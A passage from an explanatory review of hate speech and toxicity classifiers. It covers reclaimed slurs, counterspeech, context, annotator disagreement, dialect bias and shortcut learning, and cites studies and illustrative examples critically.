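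The kappa figures are weaker evidence of this disparity than they seem, because the annotators barely agreed on which uses of the n-word were reclaimed. Their majority vote is therefore an unstable standard for judging any system. The flagging rates are more direct evidence. LlamaGuard 3 flagged n-word and f-word posts at the highest rates even when the annotators considered the use reclaimed, although its policy prohibits only content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people.

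The sample limits the study too. All 300 posts are in English, and 141 come from the Dynamic collection, whose creators wrote posts to fool classifiers. Chance and colleagues also favoured posts that Detoxify scored as very toxic or not toxic at all. The models are well behind the best available in late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

To compare the systems, Chance and Chang converted their different outputs into the same two labels. If LlamaGuard 3 labeled a post unsafe, they counted this as "derogatory". But a post can use a slur in a friendly way and also threaten someone, so the system could correctly flag the post and still be counted as wrong about the slur. WildGuard's developers designed it to judge requests to chatbots, and most social media posts are not requests. It is also unclear how the study obtained written reasons from Omni-Moderation, which the paper describes elsewhere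 as producing scores.

#### Using the author's profile

One way to supply missing context is to give the classifier information about the author. MultiPRIDE, a 2026 competition on reclaimed LGBTQ+ language in tweets, let teams use the text alone or add information such as the author's profile. In one Spanish example, the author writes in their profile that people call them a feminist, a "red" and a slur for a lesbian, which makes it much more likely that the same slur in the tweet is meant in a friendly way.

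*Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) describes an entry based on the tweets' text. Its F1 for reclaimed language was 0.81 in Italian, 0.52 in Spanish and 0.31 in English. About 70% of the English tweets it labelled as reclaimed were not. The entry removed emoji before classifying the tweets, which may have discarded clues to their tone. These results come from one of 19 teams, so they do not show how well the task can be done.

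Chance and colleagues oppose predicting writers' identities to improve moderation because such predictions would support surveillance. Using only what people put in their profiles avoids guessing, but it gives less protection to those who prefer not to disclose their sexuality or race.

### Counterspeech and quotation

Counterspeech answers or condemns hate speech, often by quoting it. A classifier that reacts to the quoted words may remove both the attack and the reply, or only the reply.

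Gligorić and colleagues tested this with pairs of hateful statements and replies written by human experts. For example, one reply explains that the charge that "Jews are born greedy" comes from medieval stereotypes. An ideal system would flag every hateful statement and none of the replies:

| System | Replies flagged as hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective (toxicity) | 20.0% | 36.7% |
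| Perspective (identity attack) | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Perspective (insult) | 4.4% | 61.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

Perspective's insult score flagged the fewest replies, but only because it flagged few texts of any kind. The figures are imprecise (the 20% for toxicity has a margin of error of 7.5 percentage points either way), so the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could easily be chance.

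The errors seem to come partly from confusing use with mention. In a separate test, the team asked the models whether each text used or mentioned harmful language. GPT-4 flagged as harmful 15.8% of the replies it got wrong on this test, compared with 4.5% of those it got right. These figures combine replies to hate speech with replies to vaccine misinformation.

GPT-4's error rate also varied by target group. It wrongly flagged 12.2% of replies defending Jewish people and 0.8% of those defending migrants. It also wrongly flagged 28.6% of replies containing quotation marks, compared with 7.2% of the others, even though quotation marks should make a mention easier to recognise. Those percentages imply that only seven replies had quotation marks and that GPT-4 flagged two of them, so this finding needs testing on a larger sample. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people use quotation marks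 to distance themselves from especially severe language, which may be what the models reacted to.

GPT-4 wrongly flagged fewer replies as hateful when the team explained the use-mention distinction, gave it examples and asked it to reason step by step. The share of replies wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%.

This result is more encouraging than the one for reclaimed slurs, perhaps because the text of a reply usually shows that its author rejects the quoted claim. A reclaimed slur may come with no such evidence. But expert-written replies are probably clearer than most counterspeech, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

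More recent evidence shows that Perspective still had difficulty with mockery. One post in Chance and colleagues' 2026 collection uses a string of slurs in a silly voice to ridicule people who talk like Nazis, then condemns them outright. Perspective's identity attack score was 0.62 higher than the share of annotators who would report the post if its author belonged to the group.

### The preceding message

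A reply can be hard to judge without the message it answers. "Keep the hell out" sounds hostile on its own, but not as an answer to someone asking for the title of a film. "Great argument!" is probably sarcastic if the previous writer has just called someone "inherently stupid", even though the words sound friendly.

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) measured how often context changes whether annotators label a comment toxic. They gave two groups of annotators the same 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the preceding comment and the discussion's title. The label changed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine of these were labeled toxic only by the group that saw the context, and the other four only by the group that didn't.

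The effect seems small because nearly all the comments were harmless either way. The first group called 11 toxic and the second called 16, but they agreed on only 7, so 13 of the 20 comments that at least one group considered toxic changed label. Each group had only three annotators per comment, so some labels would probably have changed even if both groups had seen the same thing.

The team then trained classifiers on 20,000 other comments, half of them labelled in context. Classifiers that were given the preceding comment did no better than those that were not. Only 1.5% of the comments labelled in context were toxic, and even fewer can have depended on the preceding comment, so even a classifier that used context perfectly would have had little room to improve its overall score.

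Many of the same researchers later found what looks like a much larger effect. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) started with 10,000 comments, each already rated by about ten people without context. Five new annotators then rated each comment after seeing the previous comment in the conversation. The share of people who found a comment toxic changed for 33.9% of the comments. In one case, 70% of the original annotators rated as toxic a reply that accused someone of bigotry and racism. None of the new annotators did after seeing the comment it answered, which accused newcomers of ruining their own country's environment and coming to do the same again.

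The two studies differ mainly in what they counted. When Xenos and colleagues reduced their scores to "toxic" or "not toxic", the label changed for only 5.3% of comments, almost exactly the earlier figure. If the share of annotators who call a comment toxic rises from 10% to 20%, the score changes but the majority label does not. The 33.9% also overstates the effect of context, because some scores had to change regardless of context. If one of ten people had called a comment toxic, five new annotators could not match that 10%, since their share could only be 0%, 20% or more.

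Context made Wikipedia comments look more toxic overall, but in the later study it lowered the scores of 24.3% of the comments and raised those of 9.6%. The studies used different annotators and websites, so there is no obvious general rule about whether context makes people more lenient.

Sampling also affects whether context helps a classifier. Xenos and colleagues gave Perspective each comment with and without the previous comment. Adding this context made no visible difference across the whole collection, but it reduced the error on comments whose human scores had changed by at least 0.2. To find more such comments, the team trained a model to predict which ones depended on context. A moderation system could use such a model to decide when a human should read the previous comment.

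Context may help more in detecting hate speech than toxicity. Rudeness is usually visible in the comment itself, but the target of "send them back" may appear only in the message or news story it answers. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou and colleagues cite research on Spanish hate speech related to the pandemic, where adding context raised macro-F1 by up to 5.5 points. That task required several labels for each post, and a collection of posts about one contentious topic probably contains more hostility that depends on context than random Wikipedia comments do.

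### Hostility without hostile words

Implicit hate speech relies on stereotypes, coded wording or implication, without slurs or swear words. Readers have to infer part of the message, often from what they know about the targeted group or the community where the post appeared.

*On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias* (Parent, Georgiades and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Women fabricate menopausal symptoms", taken from an existing collection of tweets. It is worded as a claim about medical complaints, but it draws on a stereotype of women as deceitful and applies it to all of them. Another example accuses gay people of "contaminating our planet", a verb that implies they are dirt or disease without calling them either.

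Some words, such as "banana", have a coded hostile meaning that only readers in certain communities understand. Even a classifier or human moderator that can recognize the code needs evidence, such as the surrounding discussion, that the writer intended the hostile meaning.

Parent and colleagues tested whether classifiers that learned to recognise one form of implicit hate could recognise others. They trained three older kinds of classifier on tweets in which the name of a group came before a negative verb, as in the two examples above. They then tested them on similar tweets and on a more varied collection. Finally, they added a fifth of the varied collection to the training data and tested on the rest. The table gives the macro-F1 scores, out of 100:

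| Classifier | Similar tweets | Varied tweets | Varied tweets, after adding some to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 74.3 | 53.2 | 64.5 |
| Random forest | 70.6 | 51.3 | 71.2 |
| Naive Bayes | 73.6 | 58.6 | 71.4 |

Hateful and other tweets were about equally common, so random guessing would score around 50. On varied tweets, two of the three classifiers did little better than that. The recovery in the last column suggests that the classifiers had mostly learned one sentence pattern, and that the varied tweets were not inherently harder. Unfamiliar target groups explained only part of the drop.

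Nearly all the non-hateful tweets in the varied collection were abusive for reasons unrelated to identity, so the classifiers had to separate hate speech from other abuse. When Parent and colleagues replaced those tweets with harmless ones, two of the classifiers did worse and naive Bayes improved by only about a point, although the researchers had expected the task to become easier.

The team left out large language models because the test tweets might have been in their training data. The counterspeech experiment gives some idea of how an earlier generation of these models performed, since the hateful statements printed in the paper rely on claims about groups and contain no slurs. GPT-4 missed 20% of the hateful statements in that experiment, while Perspective's toxicity score missed 37%.

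## How people label hateful and offensive text

A classifier's error rate measures how often it disagrees with human labels, so it means little unless the labels are sound. Researchers often compare or combine datasets that each have a class called "hate speech", although their creators may have defined it differently. Even annotators who follow the same definition can disagree about a post, and their labels depend partly on their own beliefs and on the post's dialect.

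### The same label for different concepts

Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared six English collections. One was the 2017 tweet collection that separates hate speech from offensive language (Davidson in the table), and another came from Jigsaw's Kaggle competition on toxic comments:

| Collection | Texts | Main classes | How the creators found the texts |
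|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 16,914 tweets | Racism, sexism | Slurs and terms for minorities |
| Davidson | 24,802 tweets | Hate speech, offensive language | A crowdsourced list of hate terms |
| AMI | 4,000 tweets | Misogyny | Slurs, and accounts of likely victims and perpetrators |
| HatEval | 9,000 tweets | Hate speech, aggression | Tweets about immigrants and women |
| TRAC | 12,000 Facebook posts | Overt and covert aggression | Phrases common in offensive messages |
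| Kaggle | 159,571 Wikipedia comments | Toxicity and five subtypes | Not stated |

The written definitions differ enough that the same post could get different labels. Under HatEval's guidelines, hate speech against immigrants includes presenting them as competitors for government resources, so a calm complaint that refugees get all the council flats could count. Davidson's definition requires an expression of hatred or an intention to derogate, humiliate or insult, which an annotator might not find in the same complaint. Waseem's guidelines have eleven criteria, including support for hashtags such as #BanIslam. The Kaggle instructions listed types of toxicity, such as "identity hate", without defining them.

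To compare the classes by content, Fortuna and colleagues used FastText, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers (here 300) and gives similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts. They averaged the word lists in each post, then averaged the resulting lists across each class to find its centre. The cosine distance between two centres *a* and *b* is 1 − (*a* · *b*)/(|*a*||*b*|), which is 0 when *a* and *b* point in the same direction.

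Davidson's hate speech class was closest to Kaggle's identity hate and HatEval's hate speech. It was closer to Kaggle's toxic and obscene comments than to Waseem's hate speech, which combines the racist and sexist tweets. Waseem's sexist tweets were also closer to Kaggle's toxic comments than to AMI's misogynistic tweets. Fortuna and colleagues still found the hate speech classes fairly similar to one another overall. The broad classes were less similar. Kaggle's toxicity and TRAC's aggression were far apart, although both are umbrella terms for hostile language.

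These distances compare the words in the posts, not the annotators' reasons for labelling them. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) notes that most of the racist tweets in Waseem's collection are anti-Muslim and most of the sexist ones relate to an Australian television show. Such a collection would look unusual even if its annotators had used the same definition as everyone else. Its narrow subject matter may also explain why Waseem's racism class was the most uniform, which Fortuna and colleagues took as a sign that the category was well defined.

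Labels don't always follow a dataset's own scheme. Kaggle's subtypes are supposed to be kinds of toxicity, but Fortuna and colleagues found 317 comments labeled "obscene", 301 labeled "insult" and 54 labeled "identity hate" that were not labeled "toxic". Some of the 54 may be politely worded attacks that annotators considered hateful but not rude, and others may be mistakes.

The team also tested how well Perspective's toxicity score separated each class from the harmless posts in the same collection. For hate speech, F1 was higher on Davidson than on HatEval, and lower still on Kaggle, although Jigsaw had created the Kaggle collection. Fortuna and colleagues conclude that each dataset has "its own flavor of hate speech". This may be right, but some of the difference between Davidson and Kaggle would probably have appeared even if both had used the same concept of hate speech. F1 tends to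 fall when a class is rare, because false positives more easily outnumber correct flags. Hate speech made up about a quarter of the Davidson tweets in this test and no more than about a tenth of the Kaggle comments.

Such differences are hard to spot in many datasets. Only 41 of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed had their own definition, and most of the others borrowed one. Borrowing a definition makes datasets more comparable in principle, but the labels also depend on which posts the creators collected and who judged them. The creators of 73 datasets found posts by keyword search. For 78 datasets, they reported nothing about the annotators' demographics, and for 69 they did not clearly explain how they checked quality.

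### How well annotators agree

When most posts are harmless, the percentage of matching labels overstates how well annotators agree, because two people who answer "not hateful" nearly every time will usually match. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this with the formula α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected from shuffling the same labels at random.

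Suppose two annotators label 100 posts and each marks ten as hateful, but only four posts are on both lists. They disagree about 12 posts, so the observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 0.12 and simple agreement is 88%. Twenty of their 200 labels are "hateful", so the probability that two labels drawn at random differ is (2 × 20 × 180)/(200 × 199), or 0.181. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.12/0.181, or about 0.34. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends a minimum of 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty does no harm.

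#### A short definition does not help much

Agreement in studies of hate speech often falls far below both thresholds. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, collected German tweets about refugees and labelled them themselves. Their alpha was only 0.38, although they all knew the research definitions. They then asked 56 internet users to judge 20 of the tweets. Twenty-five of the users saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 relied on their own idea of hate speech. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the questions, and showing the rule did not consistently raise it.

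Participants who saw the definition did want to ban more of the tweets, 32.6% compared with 17.6% for the other group. They also gave the same answer to "Is this hate speech?" and "Should Twitter ban it?" in all but 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues think that participants adjusted their opinions to fit the definition. But the definition listed things that Twitter users "may not" do, so some participants may just have been applying the rule.

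Detailed guidelines seem to work much better. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and gave them the same 200 tweets from the Davidson collection. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance in much the same way as alpha:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
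|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

In the full Davidson collection, about 77% of the tweets are labeled "offensive" and only 6% are labeled "hate speech". Much of the task was therefore probably separating hateful tweets from merely offensive ones, which people did poorly without detailed guidance. The group given a short definition disagreed about much the same tweets as the group judging by personal feeling, which suggests that both relied on their own views.

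High agreement shows that annotators applied the guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines describe hate speech well. Annotators told to label every tweet containing a slur as hateful might agree almost perfectly and still mislabel tweets that use reclaimed slurs.

#### New definitions for old texts

In *Harmful Language Datasets*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers relabel texts from the Davidson, TRAC and Kaggle collections under five definitions. Four came from earlier work and covered toxic, abusive, offensive and hateful language. The fifth covered any text that fitted one of the other four. The team repeated each round five times with different texts.

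Agreement was low and varied from round to round. It varied least for toxicity and the catch-all label, but alpha stayed below 0.5. People judged even the texts from Davidson's hate speech subset more consistently for toxicity than for hate speech. A broad question may be easier because annotators only have to decide whether a text is bad, not why. That makes broad labels more repeatable but less useful for counting hate speech.

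Korre and colleagues also trained a neural network on Davidson's original hate speech labels. On held-out texts from the same source, its predictions matched the original labels 82% of the time, the new toxicity labels 75%, and the new hate speech labels 64%. Although it was trained to find hate speech, its predictions were closer to what later annotators called toxic than to what they called hateful.

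Narrowing the question annotators are asked can considerably reduce the number of texts that fit a category. When Parent and colleagues re-examined tweets that earlier annotators had labelled implicitly abusive, they found that only about half attacked people because of a group identity.

### Amateurs and experts

Researchers could try to improve labels by choosing better annotators. Zeerak Waseem found in 2016 that amateurs were more likely to label a tweet as hate speech than experts, who were feminist and anti-racism activists, and that training on the experts' labels improved a classifier.

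Lopez Long, O’Neil and Kübler (2021), in *On the Interaction between Annotation Quality and Classifier Performance*, re-examined 3,456 comments that crowd workers had judged abusive for another of Jigsaw's competitions. The researchers had noticed that one of these comments praised a ramen restaurant and said that Portland "does kick a little ass". They judged fewer than half of the comments to be abusive:

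| Researchers' judgment | Comments |
|---|---|
| Explicitly abusive | 1,172 |
| Implicitly abusive | 402 |
| Abusive towards oneself | 7 |
| Argumentative, but not abusive | 1,514 |
| About abuse, but not abusive | 273 |
| Ironic | 42 |
| Casual profanity | 40 |
| Otherwise not abusive | 6 |

Later work, including the paper by Parent and colleagues, cites this study as evidence that untrained annotators mistake casual profanity and argumentative language for hate speech. The study's figures give little support to the claim about profanity. Of the 1,875 comments that the researchers reclassified as harmless, only 40 (about 2%) were casual swearing, while about 81% were argumentative, meaning they criticised an idea or policy without insulting anyone. The crowd workers were also labelling toxicity rather than hate speech.

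The crowd may not have been wrong about all of these comments. Under Jigsaw's loose instructions, a comment was toxic if it was unreasonable, and a fierce argument about policy can be unreasonable. The researchers defined abuse more narrowly, so the disagreement is partly a difference in definitions. They also checked only comments that the crowd had called abusive, so they could not find abuse that the crowd had missed.

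When Lopez Long and colleagues retrained the classifier on a random sample with the stricter labels, its recall for abusive comments fell from 23% to 12%, and its macro-F1 from 65 to 59 out of 100. The share of abusive comments had also halved, leaving fewer examples to learn from, and the team suspects that the reclassified comments had been easier to detect. A high score can therefore mean that a classifier has learned the crowd's labeling habits, including any mistakes.

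### How dialect affects labels

African American English is a variety of English that is common among African Americans, though many do not use it and some other people do. It has its own grammar and vocabulary, and some words that outsiders consider rude are ordinary or friendly in it. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which means "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, a toxicity classifier, scored the first sentence at 95% and the second at 6%.

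Researchers used a program that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English. In the Davidson collection, this estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" and −0.06 with "hate speech" (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). In the large Founta collection, the correlations were 0.36 for "abusive" and 0.14 for "hateful". Annotators therefore associated the dialect mainly with offensiveness rather than hatred.

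Classifiers trained on these labels learned the association. Among tweets in the Davidson dataset that annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier wrongly flagged as offensive 46% of those in African American English, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was still higher for African American English (94% versus 88%), probably because annotators had labelled so many of those tweets offensive. Comparing accuracy alone would therefore have hidden the higher rate of false flags.

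#### Results from five collections

Davidson and colleagues trained simple classifiers on five Twitter collections and applied them to millions of other tweets, which they divided into "black-aligned" and "white-aligned" according to the users' typical language. The table shows the share that each classifier assigned to the main harmful classes:

| Training collection | Class | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
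|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem (activists' labels) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Using expert annotators may not remove the problem, since the classifier trained on the activists' labels (last row) flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often.

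Nobody had labelled the tweets in this test, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in how often people wrote sexist or abusive things. To check, Davidson and colleagues compared tweets containing the same word. Among tweets with the "-a" spelling of the n-word, the Davidson classifier classified 57.8% of the black-aligned ones as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. The gap for hate speech had reversed, as one would hope if the word is more often hostile when white people use it. But the classifier still classified more of the black-aligned tweets as offensive (41.8% versus 34.7%).

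The keyword test suggests that part of the original gap came from differences in vocabulary. The bias remains, because the classifier still labelled as hate speech well over half of the black-aligned tweets containing a word that is commonly friendly. Keyword searches probably contribute to the bias by collecting many harmless tweets in African American English that contain words on a hate speech list. Annotators who don't know the dialect may then mislabel them. Davidson and colleagues point out that 48% of the crowd workers who labelled the Founta collection were in Venezuela, and that its creators did not examine whether this affected the results.

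#### Telling annotators about the dialect

Sap and colleagues tested whether more information would change people's labels. They took 1,351 tweets and recruited separate groups of annotators for three versions of the task. One group saw only the text. Another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, with instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The remaining group had to consider the author's likely race directly. The figures show how often annotators answered "yes" for tweets in African American English:

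| Information given | Offensive to me | Could be offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information made annotators significantly less likely to believe that a tweet could offend anyone, but only the information about race significantly changed whether they were offended themselves.

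The experiment is good evidence that some "offensive" labels come from missing context, but it does not show how many of the original labels were wrong. About 75% of the annotators were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The questions were also about offence, and dialect had little connection with the "hate speech" label in the Davidson collection, so the same context might change hate speech labels much less.

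### How annotators' beliefs affect labels

Two people who see the same information can still disagree because they have different views about race or free speech. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans about their attitudes and had them rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were harmless and written in African American English, and five contained swearing but no attack.

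For the anti-Black posts, the strongest predictor of racism ratings was a scale of racist beliefs, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities. People who scored higher on the scale tended to see less racism in the posts (correlation −0.57). Racism ratings also correlated with belief in the harm of hate speech (0.53), support for unrestricted offensive speech (−0.47) and conservative politics (−0.44). Participants' race mattered less. Black participants rated the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 out of 5 on average and white participants at 3.59, and their ratings of racism did not differ significantly.

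Some of the anti-Black posts make claims close to those the scale measures, such as that racism against Black people isn't "that big of a deal". The strong correlation may therefore partly mean that people don't consider their own opinions racist. The effect still matters for labelling, because annotators who share a common prejudice are likely not to flag posts that express it.

A second study was closer to ordinary annotation, with 173 people rating 571 posts and six ratings per post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again tended to rate anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. Across the two studies, more conservative annotators tended to rate African American English as more toxic, and those with conservative or traditionalist attitudes also rated swearing as more toxic. A group of annotators could therefore be strict about profanity and lenient about racism, which would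 make a classifier trained on their labels more likely to confuse rudeness with hate.

Sap and colleagues found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on the racist beliefs scale. This does not mean that Perspective's annotators held racist beliefs, because many of the posts contained no rude words, and a system that relied on wording would also have given them low scores.

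Such correlations show little about how annotators reason, or whether they try to set their beliefs aside to follow the instructions. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) identifies this limitation in studies based on questionnaires. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for personal opinions and gave no definition of toxicity. Detailed guidelines might have reduced the effect of beliefs, as they reduced disagreement in the experiment with the 200 tweets.

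### Enforcing one definition or recording many views

A dataset's creators can try to reduce disagreement among annotators by having them all apply one written definition, whether or not they agree with it. Röttger and colleagues call this prescriptive annotation. In what they call descriptive annotation, annotators give their own opinions and the creators keep the differences.

Annotators might have to decide whether a post is hate speech if it wishes Catholics well but tells them to leave the country. Prescriptive guidelines might define any call to exclude a religious group as hate speech, so answering "no" would be a mistake. A descriptive survey would instead report the percentage of annotators who answered "yes", which might be 40%.

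#### The case for one definition

A platform must apply its rules to everyone, so it needs labels that follow those rules. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also recommends prescriptive guidelines for content moderation. Disagreement between annotators is then useful because it shows that either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear. People outside the project can also read the definition in the guidelines and object to it.

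Guidelines never cover every case. Röttger and colleagues cite the guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which were 300 pages long when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. Annotators need time and training to use such a document, and have to rely on their own judgment where it has gaps. Whoever chooses the definition may also overlook the people it is meant to protect. If the guidelines don't cover African American English, annotators can follow them perfectly and still label friendly posts in that dialect as offensive.

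Another way to limit personal judgment is to leave the term "hate speech" off the annotation form. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), which presents a scheme for labeling reader comments on news about migration and LGBTIQ+ matters in Malta, recommends this because there is no clear boundary between hate speech and other discriminatory language.

#### The case for many views

Descriptive labels show which posts divide people and which groups are on each side. Röttger and colleagues cite a study across eight countries in which people agreed that support for mass murder was very harmful but disagreed widely about sexually explicit language. A single label for each text would hide where people agree and where they don't. Researchers can also train a classifier to predict the share of people who would object to a post, or how members of a particular group would judge it.

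But the results describe only the people who took part. To represent a population's views of each post, researchers need dozens or hundreds of annotators per post. The study with 641 participants had that many for only 15 posts. It is also hard to tell a sincere minority opinion from a careless label, because there is no correct answer to check against. Statistical models can at least adjust for annotators who are generally harsher or more lenient than others.

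Many datasets fall between the two approaches. Annotators get a short definition that leaves much to personal opinion, and a majority vote then decides the label as though there were one correct answer. Wang and colleagues found that 48 datasets used a simple majority rule, while only eight used meetings to resolve disagreements. If two of ten annotators belong to the group under attack and only they recognise a coded insult, a majority vote labels the post harmless. Under detailed guidelines, the team could correct the label after hearing their explanation and add the code to the guidelines. A descriptive dataset would keep their answers visible.

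#### Matching the approach to the use

Prescriptive annotation suits a moderator enforcing a policy, a prosecutor screening posts for possible crimes, or a researcher counting hate speech under a stated definition. For these uses, a few trained annotators are usually more useful than a large untrained crowd. Descriptive annotation suits a study of what different groups find hateful, or a platform that wants to know how users would react to a new rule.

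The descriptive approach suits toxicity, as Perspective defines it, better than hate speech, because a careful survey of a forum's members could help show what makes them leave. Whether a post attacks people for a protected characteristic depends much more on the definition of hate speech, so collecting more personal opinions cannot settle it. A forum that wants to measure both may need different instructions, and possibly different annotators, for each.

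## Why classifiers mistake offensive language for hate

A classifier can still confuse hateful posts with offensive ones when its training labels are consistent. It learns whichever features of a text best predict the labels, and in many collections those are slurs and swear words. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, the 2017 study that produced the Davidson tweet collection, describes an attempt to train a classifier to distinguish hate speech from offensive language.

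### The Davidson study

The team began with Hatebase, an online list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. The team then found 33,458 Twitter users who had posted such terms, downloaded their 85.4 million tweets, and drew a random sample of about 25,000 that contained a listed term. At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The team told them that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. A majority agreed on a label for 24,802 tweets.

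A majority of workers labeled only 5% of the tweets as hate speech, and they were unanimous on just 1.3%. They labeled another 76% as offensive. Most of the rest were harmless, including some collected only because "bird" and "charlie" were on the list. A filter that flagged every tweet with a listed term as hate speech would have been wrong about 19 times out of 20.

The team then trained a logistic regression on short runs of words, grammatical patterns, sentiment and a few other features. Its overall F1 was 0.90. For hate speech, precision was only 0.44 and recall 0.61, which gives an F1 of 0.51. The overall figure is much higher because most of the tweets were offensive, and the model classified those well.

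The paper stresses that the classifier labelled "only 5%" of the offensive tweets as hate speech, and presents this as an improvement on earlier work that had merged the two categories. But offensive tweets are so much more common than hateful ones that these errors outnumber the hateful tweets the classifier finds. Of every 1,000 tweets in the collection, about 50 are hateful and 760 are offensive. The classifier finds about 30 of the hateful tweets, but it also labels 38 offensive tweets and about 3 harmless ones as hate speech. Fewer than half of the tweets it labels as hate speech are therefore hateful. For 90% of those labels to be correct with the same recall, it could mislabel only about 3 of the 950 tweets that are not hateful.

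Even these scores may be too favourable. The team held out some tweets while choosing between methods, but trained the final model on the whole dataset and used it to label the same tweets. If the published scores come from those labels, as the paper seems to imply, they partly reflect how well the model fitted the tweets it was trained on.

In *Modeling Offensive Language as a Distinct Class for Hate Speech Detection*, Kim (2025) tested a neural network called RoBERTa on 2,479 tweets held out from the same collection. Averaged over five runs, its precision for hate speech was 0.46 and its recall 0.43. It mislabelled an even smaller share of the offensive tweets as hateful, 3.6%, but this still produced about 70 false alarms, compared with 63 hateful tweets correctly identified. It labelled 49% of the hateful tweets as merely offensive.

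In the original study, the tweets that scored highest for hate speech tended to contain several racial or homophobic slurs. False alarms included quoted rap lyrics and everyday uses of the n-word with the "-a" spelling. But the classifier failed to flag a tweet with no slurs or swear words that said anyone who isn't an Anglo-Saxon Protestant has no right to be alive in the United States.

Some of the classifier's apparent errors were really annotation mistakes. Annotators had labelled a tweet calling curiosity "a b\*tch" as hate speech, and the classifier's different label was arguably correct. They also tended to label racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but sexist ones as only offensive. A classifier trained on such labels will probably make the same distinction and miss some hatred of women, even though the study's definition of hate speech covers insults to any group.

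### How a classifier learns the wrong cue

Hateful and offensive posts share much of their vocabulary. In the tweets Davidson et al. studied, the "-er" spelling of the n-word appeared mostly in hate speech, but the "-a" spelling and the b-word appeared in both hateful and offensive tweets. They also cite a study of anti-Black tweets in which offensive words were the reason for 86% of decisions to label a tweet racist.

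A small invented model shows what happens next. Suppose that 27% of the training posts without a swear word are hateful, compared with 69% of those with one. A logistic regression that looks only for swearing would start from a total of ln(0.27/0.73), or −1.0. Since ln(0.69/0.31) is 0.8, a swear word would add 1.8. Now give four other words small weights: +0.6 for "Catholics", +0.4 for "country", −0.4 for "wish" and −0.6 for "well". The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns each total into a score:

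| Post | Total | Score | Score after adding harmless profane posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Forty minutes on this platform and still no f\*\*\*ing train." | −1.0 + 1.8 = 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| "I wish Catholics well, but they don't belong in this country and it is time for them to leave." | −1.0 − 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.4 = −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| "Catholics should get the f\*\*\* out of this country." | −1.0 + 0.6 + 1.8 + 0.4 = 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

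At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags the complaint about the train but not the polite call for expulsion. It classifies the third post correctly, but mostly because of the swear word.

The last column shows the effect of adding harmless profane posts to the training data until only 33% of the profane posts are hateful. The weight of a swear word falls from 1.8 to 0.3, and the classifier no longer flags the complaint. It still misses the polite post, whose score never depended on swearing. To catch that post, the model would need to train on polite hateful posts and have some way to represent what "they don't belong" means after the name of a group.

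The swear word in this model is a shortcut, a feature that often accompanies a label in the training data but does not define the category. Neural networks can learn shortcuts too. They can represent the difference between cursing a train and cursing Catholics, but training only teaches them to if ignoring it causes errors.

#### Keyword sampling

When researchers collect posts by searching for slurs, nearly every hateful post they find contains one. Politely worded hate is rare in the resulting dataset, so a classifier that misses it makes few extra errors on that data.

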